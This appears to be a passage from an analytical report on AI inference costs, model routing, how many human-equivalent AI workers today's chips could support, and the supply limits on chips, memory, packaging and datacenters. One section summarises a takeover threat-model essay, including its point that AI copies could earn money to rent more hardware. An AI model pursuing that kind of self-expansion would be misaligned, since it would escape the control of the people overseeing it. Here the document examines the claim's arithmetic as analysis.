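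More reasoning can lower the total cost. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs with written notes only, GPT-6 Astra cost $49,791 with no reasoning effort and $26,098 with the maximum, and it scored higher with the maximum. This may be because a model that reasons before it acts wastes fewer steps, so there are fewer rounds of reading the screen to pay for.

Longer tasks also cost more, because they need more tokens and longer contexts. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. The token bill for a task at the horizon would then also grow tenfold, even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost stayed constant. A rise in cost per task therefore doesn't by itself make AI less competitive with people.

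Customers add to the effect by moving to each new model as it comes out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching any given score had fallen steeply, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. An employer who upgrades at every release may never pay less, but gets better work for the money.

Costs rose less in recent releases than in the 2025 figures. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at maximum effort, about 15% more than its predecessor. OpenAI had reported a lower cost per task in several of its own evaluations, so whether the cost rose or fell depends on the work. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a lower list price per token.

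### Sending easy work to cheap models

An employer can route tasks between models, sending each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well and keeping the expensive one for the rest. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) describes two recent routing products. Google's Gemini agent picks between Gemini and Claude models for each job based on quality and cost, and Microsoft has released a small model that only routes requests.

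The saving can be large. At the list prices used earlier, an hour of agent work costs $10.58 with Fable 5.2 and 36 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Suppose the cheap model can do 80% of an employer's tasks, and the employer always tries it first and passes the failures on to Fable 5.2. If both models take the same time, the average cost is:

$0.36 + 0.2 × $10.58 = $2.48

This is 77% less than using Fable 5.2 throughout, but the employer has to notice the failures. In this example, routing saves money only if the extra checking, beyond what Fable 5.2's output would have needed anyway, costs less than about $8.10 per hour of agent work. Automatic tests cost much less than that, but ten minutes of an engineer's time can cost more.

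An expensive model can also prepare work for a cheap one. Agno, which sells tools for building agents, had GPT-5.6 write notes on ARC-AGI-3 games and gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score rose from 37 to 96, and its output fell from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. Agno has a commercial interest in this result, and notes like these help most when later tasks closely resemble earlier ones. Much office work is repetitive in this way, so a firm could use a frontier model to work out a procedure once and then have a cheap model follow it many times.

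When an employer can route parts of a job to different models, some parts become affordable before others. A frontier model may be too expensive for the whole job while cheap models already do most of it, so the employer pays the high price only for the rest.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Competition among hosts keeps the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of the chips, so a developer of closed models can charge a large premium only for abilities that open models lack. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

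In July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on the day that Artificial Analysis published its results for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which scored one point lower. DeepSeek's model still cost about 60% less per task, partly because DeepSeek discounts cached input by about 98%, while most of the industry discounts it by 90%. On those figures, Luna had cost more than 12 times as much per task as DeepSeek's model before the cut. The timing doesn't prove that DeepSeek caused the cut, but such a large price gap would have been hard to sustain.

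*AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that firms were already turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last.

Competition from open models is weakest at the top of the market. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted science scores against cost in November 2025, open models held most of the low-cost and middle-cost positions, but most of the highest scores came from closed models. A year later, open models were far behind on some new abilities. On ARC Prize's list, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had reached 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by October 2026 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Until an open model can play ARC-AGI-3's games, OpenAI's competitors for that work are other closed developers, such as Anthropic and Google.

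## How many copies could today's hardware run?

An employer who finds an agent cheaper than a person can use it only if a supplier has the chips to run it. In October 2025, Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much work OpenAI's chips could do if GPT-5 spent all day on tasks within its ability. It counted in human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of inference that does one person's eight-hour working day, however many copies share the work:

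human-equivalent workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's working day

### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. One started with the about 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used for inference. Epoch AI assumed these chips run at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

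The other began with usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as many tokens again for software that calls OpenAI's models directly:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens

Combining the two ranges gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the figure is plausible, although Google's total probably includes input as well as output tokens.

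The number of tokens in a person's working day is harder to estimate. People think many more words than they speak or write, so Epoch AI started from a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. An alternative estimate is based on METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 uses 100,000 to one million tokens for an hour of human work, or 0.8 million to 8 million for a day.

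| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. It implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day, well inside the METR range.

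The METR conversion deserves more weight than the thinking-speed conversion, because it is based on how many tokens the model uses to finish a job. The latter works only if a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought, and there is no particular reason why it should. But METR's tasks are all technical, and the conversion could be very different for other work. In Epoch AI's example of translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest.

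### Dividing by the brain

Some forecasters have skipped tokens altogether and divided the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and says its own estimate of 7 million is about 500 times larger. It is actually 70 times larger, or 60 times larger than the unrounded figure.

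Working hours explain part of the remaining gap. A simulated brain that never rested would work three eight-hour shifts a day, so 116,000 of them would do the work of about 350,000 employees. That cuts the gap to a factor of about 20.

The rest arises because GPT-5 needs far fewer operations than the brain supposedly does. At the METR rates, GPT-5 does a day's work in between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 operations. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second would perform 2.9 × 10^19 in eight hours, which is 6 to 360 times as many. For tasks that GPT-5 can do, the token method is clearly better, because it is based on the computation the model actually uses. The brain method might still help with estimates for a future system that could do everything a person can, since nobody knows how many tokens that would take, but estimates of the brain's computing speed are very uncertain.

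### Reusing the training hardware

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, makes a much larger estimate by starting instead from the hardware used for training. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so a developer that has just trained a human-level system already has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to how much compute human-level AI would need. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and use 10^14 operations a second to run:

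10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion and added that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on how much compute each copy needs. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 used 172 times as much compute at its highest setting as at its lower one. If a human-level system needed that much more compute to reason through its job, the number of copies would fall from 300 million to about 1.7 million.

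Training runs are also still far below 10^30 operations. GPT-6 Astra's is the largest with an estimate in Our World in Data's charts of Epoch AI's model database, at about 9.4 × 10^26. That would support only 300,000 copies for a year if each used as much computation as Karnofsky assumed. But today's models use less. GPT-5 uses between 3.5 × 10^12 and 2.1 × 10^13 operations a second when it writes 35 tokens a second. If GPT-6 Astra is similar, the computation used to train it could run 1.4 million to 8.5 million copies for a year. The real number is probably several times lower, because chips waste more of their capacity in inference than in training, and agents also need computation to read.

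In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, similarly expects that developers could use the resources that trained a very powerful AI to run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He notes that this number of instances matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

### A million fast copies

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies of a superhuman AI researcher at 50 times human thinking speed. Its more detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. That is about 50 times the human thinking speed in Epoch AI's conversion, so the two sources use similar figures for that speed.

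Dean based his estimate on memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode speed, rather than on how fast the chips can calculate. He imagined 1,000 specialised inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory, and a model with 10 trillion weights. The weights take up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory, and the KV caches of 440 users take up another 11 terabytes. The 1,000 chips can then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The company could get faster copies by spreading the model over groups of ten chips and serving only ten users per group. It would then have 1,000 copies running at 1,350 tokens a second each.

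The fast arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total output falls by more than 90%. A developer would accept that loss only for work it cannot split up. Dean guessed that the company would choose an arrangement between the two.

| | Hardware | What a copy can do | Speed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | Whatever GPT-5 can do | Not specified | 7 million workers |
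| Cold Takes | The chips that trained the model, about 2036 | Any remote job | About human | 300 million copies |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's compute, end of 2027 | Research beyond any human's ability | 50 times human | 600,000 copies |

Dean's estimate of 600,000 copies looks like the smallest, but at 430 tokens a second each, they would write about 22 trillion tokens a day. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's use of GPT-5. If a human-equivalent worker produces 2.7 million tokens per working day, the copies would match 8 million workers. If workers are instead measured by the speed of human thought, the copies would match more than 90 million.

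The three estimates differ mainly in what they assume the copies can do. Epoch AI counted work that a model on sale in 2025 could already finish. Karnofsky and Dean assumed systems that did not yet exist and had to guess their running costs. Dean also assumed the company would give only 6% of its compute to running AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments.

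### Who uses the world's AI chips?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean had forecast 18 million. Many of the newest chips were not yet running, since cloud companies need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The sales data, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, don't subtract retired chips, but these are probably a small share because most of the chips are new.

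In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much of this compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows each median divided by the operating total of 12 million to 16 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11–15% |
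| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4–5% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the operating total. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably went to smaller developers, hosts of open-weight models, and systems that don't write text, such as those that choose what people see on social media.

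A company may use more or less compute than it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute, but around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services unrelated to frontier models. The OpenAI figure probably omits the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%.

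More recent figures cover spending and shipments but not how many chips each developer has. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the same quarter, more than all the compute OpenAI had nine months earlier.

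### Updating the count

Epoch AI's figures of 7 million workers and 480,000 H100 equivalents work out to 14.6 workers per H100 equivalent. Applying that ratio to the newer hardware figures gives a rough update. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and the third row below is based on the assumption that the other four developers did the same.

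| Hardware running a model like GPT-5 | H100 equivalents | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips, original estimate | 480,000 | 7 million |
| OpenAI's inference chips, December 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| Inference chips of all five developers, December 2025 | 3.1 million | 45 million |
| Every operating AI chip, December 2025 | 12 to 16 million | 175 to 230 million |

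Another year of growth makes these numbers considerably larger. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents, counts only calculating speed, while Li's index also includes memory and the links between chips. If OpenAI's inference hardware has grown at one of these rates since December 2025, it could now supply 33 million to 58 million workers. All the world's AI chips could supply roughly 450 million to 1.1 billion.

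All of these figures are based on the 7 million estimate and share its uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval runs from about one seventeenth of the median to 43 times it, so the 58 million could be anything from 3 million to 2.5 billion. The figures also assume the model is GPT-5, which is more than a year old. OpenAI has not published the data needed to calculate the same number for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model takes ten times as much compute for a day's work, the hardware could run only a tenth as many workers.

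The rack calculations for Kimi K2.6 offer a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's hardware. On its capabilities index, Epoch AI gives K2.6 a score close to GPT-5's. The GB200 and GB300 chips in the calculation made up about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so their share of the 175 million to 230 million workers would be 70 million to 93 million. At 2.7 million output tokens per working day, the racks could supply:

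| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per day | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,730 trillion | 640 million |
| 25,000 | 520 trillion | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 43 trillion | 16 million |

The estimate of 70 million to 93 million copies falls between the results for typical coding requests and very long ones. The rack figures assume that chips are busy day and night, which raises the count, and that agents reread everything at every step, which lowers it. The amount of context an agent carries affects the count about as much as several years of new chips would.

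### Three estimates of about 7 million

Two independent writers reached totals very close to Epoch AI's. Milkweed's *Compute as People* used METR's cost data to estimate that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the Nvidia chips installed at the end of 2024, equivalent to roughly 4 million H100s, could do the work of 8 million people. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on a personal blog, estimated that the world's chips could run 6.8 million agents in early 2026. It assumed that 60% of 6 million chips handled inference and that each agent wrote 100 tokens a second.

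The three totals agree mostly by coincidence. Epoch AI's 7 million is for OpenAI alone, while the Milkweed and 01.me totals are for the whole world. Those two also count agents working at the same moment rather than working days, and an agent that runs around the clock does three working days in 24 hours. After converting to working days, both estimates come to about six workers per inference chip, compared with Epoch AI's 14.6.

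Milkweed's ratio of six workers per chip is probably too low, because Milkweed treats the price customers pay for tokens as the cost of the chips. If half of that price is margin, the ratio doubles to 12. The 01.me estimate assumes that eight chips produce at most 3,000 tokens a second, while Epoch AI's rack figure for short requests is about 44,000 for the same number of chips. At six workers per chip, the world's operating chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied 72 million to 96 million workers, less than a tenth of the billion knowledge workers both writers use for comparison.

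### From workers on paper to work done

The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many things that current models can't do with any amount of compute. If a model can do 70% of a job, a person still has to do the rest. Models can also do some things that no person can, which a count in units of human work leaves out.

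People also have to check the output. If a colleague needs ten minutes to check each hour's worth of work, as in the earlier break-even example, then checking the output of 58 million human-equivalent workers would occupy nearly 10 million people full time.

The number of copies running is usually much smaller than the number of human-equivalent workers. Suppose each copy works four times as fast as a person and never stops. It does 12 eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, so about 580,000 copies could do the work of 7 million people. Epoch AI's count doesn't account for this speed, which matters a great deal for work whose steps must be done in order. One fast copy can finish a 12-day task in a day, while 12 copies working at human speed may not be able to divide the task.

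Speed helps less when an agent has to wait for something else, such as an experiment, a slow program or a person's reply. 01.me guesses that agents are 10 to 100 times as productive as people on code and documents but no faster at operating ordinary desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

Demand also varies over the day, and a supplier needs spare chips for its busiest hours. 01.me allows for this by assuming that chips are half idle on average. Epoch AI's assumption that chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed probably covers some of the same idle time, so halving its estimate too would double-count some of it. But Epoch AI's estimate spreads a day's tokens over all 24 hours. If every employer wanted its agents during the same eight-hour shift, the same chips could supply only about 19 million workers instead of 58 million. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that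 Anthropic had responded to such peaks by cutting customers' quotas at busy times and rewarding those who use its models at other hours.

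## How quickly can the supply of AI chips grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year, and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. A yearly growth factor converts into a doubling time like this:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Computing capacity therefore doubles every 6.8 months and memory bandwidth every 5.9 months. When Epoch AI put both trends into its rack model, the world's token output from a model of fixed size grew at about the same rate as computing capacity, the slower of the two, for both short and long requests. At that rate, the number of copies of a given model that the world's chips can run doubles about every seven months, even without better software. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year would mean a doubling time of nearly nine months.

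### More chips or better chips?

OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough split between the two, because the company has published the electrical power of the datacenters it rents. That power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 3.1-fold a year. Over the same two years, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, or 4.1-fold a year. Dividing one rate by the other gives:

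4.1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.3

Each watt therefore did about 1.3 times as much calculation each year, and the rest of the growth came from more hardware.

Worldwide spending data support the same conclusion. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so each year's purchases should add about 2.2 times as much compute as the previous year's (1.7 × 1.3). According to Epoch AI, the actual increase in 2025 was 2.7-fold.

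A better chip can also use more silicon. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, or about 2.4 H100 equivalents per chip. But each of these chips contains two large pieces of silicon, while an H100 contains one, so the gain per piece was only about 20%. Most of the improvement came from using more silicon, so it did not reduce the amount factories must make for a given amount of computing power.

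The stock of compute can keep growing for a while even if production stops growing. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100 equivalents, so about 13 million of them were sold that year. If sales stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by about 67% in 2026 and 40% in 2027. Growing the stock 3.4-fold in 2026 would require sales of 48 million, more than three and a half times the 2025 level.

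### From order to rack

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon and AMD design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. Designers have to choose a manufacturing process years before they sell a chip, because the chip's layout depends on it, so a company that needs chips next year can only order designs that already exist. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a technology and product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years.

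TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers in a long series of steps. Each wafer yields many separate pieces, called dies. TSMC's main rivals are Samsung and Intel. TSMC sells several generations of its process, such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm, and newer generations have smaller numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC held 82 days of inventory. Much of a chip manufacturer's inventory is unfinished wafers, so a wafer probably spends around three months in the factory.

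High-bandwidth memory comes from different companies, mainly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. It consists of stacks of 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. Large buyers reserve it years ahead. SK hynix has signed supply agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years. By October 2026 it had settled its volumes and prices for 2027, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, a report on the company's earnings call.

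The processor dies and memory stacks then have to sit side by side in one package, close enough to exchange data at very high speed. TSMC does most of this packaging too, using a method called CoWoS. Intel offers an alternative, which Wei welcomed because TSMC can't package enough chips itself. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that the shortage has also pushed work to independent assembly and testing firms.

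Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the packages on circuit boards and build the boards into racks. This assembly needs far less specialised equipment than chipmaking, so it is probably the easiest stage to expand. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips to fill about 48,000 racks of 72 chips each. Installing the racks can be quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late that year it needed only weeks.

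### Why does a new factory take years?

A chip factory needs a cleanroom with almost no dust in the air and machines that few companies make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Once the machines are in place, engineers spend months adjusting them until enough of the dies on each wafer work.

张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, gives the company's schedule for its 3nm factories:

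| New 3nm factory | Stage in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | On schedule | 2028 |

In Arizona, installing and adjusting the machines will take at least nine months after the building is finished. The new factory in Tainan should start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement, which is fast because TSMC already makes 3nm chips in the same science park. A new process takes much longer, and TSMC estimates five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production for A14, the generation after 2nm.

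Packaging factories are simpler but still slow to expand. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that buyers wait at least seven to nine months for packaging machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that a new factory takes three years to reach full output.

Redirecting an existing factory avoids most of these steps, because the cleanroom, many of the machines and the staff are already there. TSMC is converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to 3nm work, and also moves production between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue from 3nm wafers rose by about 28%, while revenue from 5nm wafers barely changed. This is consistent with such a shift, though some of the rise may have come from higher prices or more efficient production.

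A memory maker can similarly switch DRAM production from phones to AI servers. But high-bandwidth memory needs more production capacity per gigabyte, so a line that switches to it produces less memory.

### Which stage is the tightest?

Memory is probably the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips in late 2026. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue rose 328% from a year earlier and that 80% of it was operating profit. SK hynix expects the global memory shortage to last through 2030. On its earnings call, it said that its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers had requested more than twice what it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

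Profit margins alone are weak evidence of scarcity, because suppliers differ in how much they raise prices during a shortage. TSMC's operating margin in the same quarter was 58.7%, but Wei had said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four or five times over, because its customers could not survive it. Wafers could therefore be as scarce as memory without being as profitable. Orders can also overstate demand, because customers may request more than they need when they expect to receive only part of an order.

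Buyers' changes to their own products are more convincing evidence. Some buyers plan to use memory stacks of 8 dies instead of 12. SK hynix says this lets them get more stacks from a limited supply, since the dies in two 12-die stacks are enough for three 8-die stacks. If the dies have the same capacity, each 8-die stack holds a third less data. An AI chip with the same number of stacks then has less room for KV caches and can serve fewer users at once, but the buyer can build more chips. SK hynix expects newer dies with more capacity to make up much of the difference.

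Packaging is also a serious constraint. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported a possible price rise of up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. But packaging capacity is growing faster than TSMC's total investment. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, and Chen's figure for 2027 is at least 200,000. The 2026 and 2027 figures imply growth of about 54% in 2027. All of these capacity figures come from industry reports, not company forecasts.

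The number of finished packages will grow more slowly than that if the packages keep getting larger. TSMC's largest packages in production cover about five times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and the company is developing ones that cover nine and 14 times that printable area. A wafer holds roughly 44% fewer packages at nine times the area than at five, although each one contains more computing power.

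Wafers also remain in short supply. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3nm and 2nm capacity, most of which went to Nvidia and Apple. In October, Wei said TSMC was expanding but customers kept raising their orders, so he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). In late November, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (DIGITIMES, 2026) still described advanced capacity as short.

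Nearly all this evidence comes from suppliers, who can charge more when buyers expect a long shortage, so it is stronger evidence that a shortage exists than of the year it will end. Easing the shortage at only one stage of production would also help less than the size of that shortage suggests, because a processor die is useless without memory and packaging.

### How much can AI take from phones and computers?

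If TSMC gave all its smartphone wafer capacity to high-performance computing, production in that category would grow by about 31%, using revenue as a rough measure of capacity. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips as well as processors for servers and personal computers, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones brought in 21%, and 21 ÷ 68 is about 31%.

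Transferring existing factory capacity to AI chips could not sustain this growth for long. If better chips provide 1.3-fold growth a year, the number of chips has to grow about 2.6-fold a year for total compute to keep growing 3.4-fold. The table shows how long different transfers of capacity could sustain that growth without new factories.

| Capacity that AI takes over at TSMC | Growth in AI chips | Time on trend |
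|---|---|---|
| All smartphone work | 1.3-fold | 3 months |
| Everything outside high-performance computing | 1.5-fold | 5 months |
| Everything, if AI is now only half of high-performance computing | 2.9-fold | 14 months |

These figures treat shares of revenue as shares of capacity. Phone chips may bring in less money per wafer than AI chips, in which case a transfer would free more capacity than the table assumes. But some of TSMC's lines are too old to make AI chips, and AI datacenters also need ordinary processors. Wei reports that agents are increasing demand for these processors.

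At TSMC, AI has so far taken most of the new capacity without displacing phone chips. Between the second and third quarters, high-performance computing accounted for about 80% of the company's revenue growth, while smartphone revenue rose 10%. But Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products. A phone maker that pays more for memory may sell fewer phones or put less memory in each, leaving more memory for AI servers.

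Memory makers have little room to supply more DRAM to AI datacenters without taking it from other buyers. SK hynix expects the industry to be able to meet around 25% more DRAM demand in 2027. Suppose AI datacenters now buy 40 of every 100 units of DRAM, a figure invented for this example. With 125 units available the next year, they could buy 65, or 63% more, if everyone else bought the same amount. Growing their purchases 3.4-fold would take 136 units, more than the whole industry would make. AI's compute could still grow faster than its memory supply, but only if each chip used less memory.

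Growth after that requires new factories, and investment in them is rising much more slowly than 3.4-fold. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capacity and equipment in 2026. Bloomberg's average of analysts' forecasts for 2027 is $75 billion, about 21% more, and the Swiss bank UBS forecasts $90 billion. AI chip output doesn't have to grow at the same rate as spending, since TSMC can also raise output with better methods and give AI a larger share.

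Buyers' budgets also become a limit. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. For compute to keep growing 4-fold a year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even with more cost-effective chips. Two doublings would bring it to $4 trillion. Epoch AI considers growth on this scale feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending stopped growing, the stock of compute would still rise for years, but more and more slowly.

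### The fear of building too much

A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and its owner has to pay for it whether or not customers keep ordering. Memory makers in particular have repeatedly all expanded during booms, only for prices to collapse in the gluts that followed. A supplier may therefore choose to leave some demand unmet.

TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts for this reason. Wei believes each customer is telling him the truth about its own plans, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three cloud companies each expect to win half of the same market, together they will order enough chips for one and a half times that market. TSMC now sends its own staff to check construction and power supply at datacenters in the United States, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. In October it reported that the results of these checks were good.

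SK hynix protects itself with the way it builds and with long-term contracts, which cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts keep prices within an agreed range and include deposits that make it costly for customers to back out. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle is giving way, for now, to a business that depends on contracts and limited supply.

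SK hynix is also building the shells of new factories ahead of schedule, at Yongin and Cheongju in South Korea. It will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This completes one of the slowest steps early and postpones much of the spending on equipment. If demand holds up, SK hynix can then add output sooner than a company that still has to build. But it warns that more factories won't bring a proportional rise in supply, because advanced memory takes more work to make and finer manufacturing processes add less capacity per wafer than they used to.

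### China's separate supply

Chinese developers have limited access to this supply chain. The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It has since changed its rules more than once on which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

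Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce defects, so a factory of a given size produces fewer working chips.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI datacenters, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less calculation for the same amount of electricity. China has plenty of energy, and cheap power can make up for the chips' poor efficiency but not for their short supply.

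If Horinger's capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would take about two years and two months to reach the current size of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between their countries, because a country can spread its chips over many datacenters and its companies can rent compute abroad. Chinese developers can also get more work out of each chip by designing more efficient models, as DeepSeek did when it shrank the cache for V4.1 Flash.

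## How quickly can a datacenter be built and powered?

AI chips need a building, a cooling system and a very large supply of electricity before they can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that the largest US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. One gigawatt is enough electricity for about a million US homes. A site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the rest pays for the building, land, labour, cooling and electrical equipment.

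A site's power can mean its IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts these overheads at another 20% to 50% on top of IT power, so a site with 800 megawatts of IT power has about one gigawatt of facility power.

### From empty land to running chips

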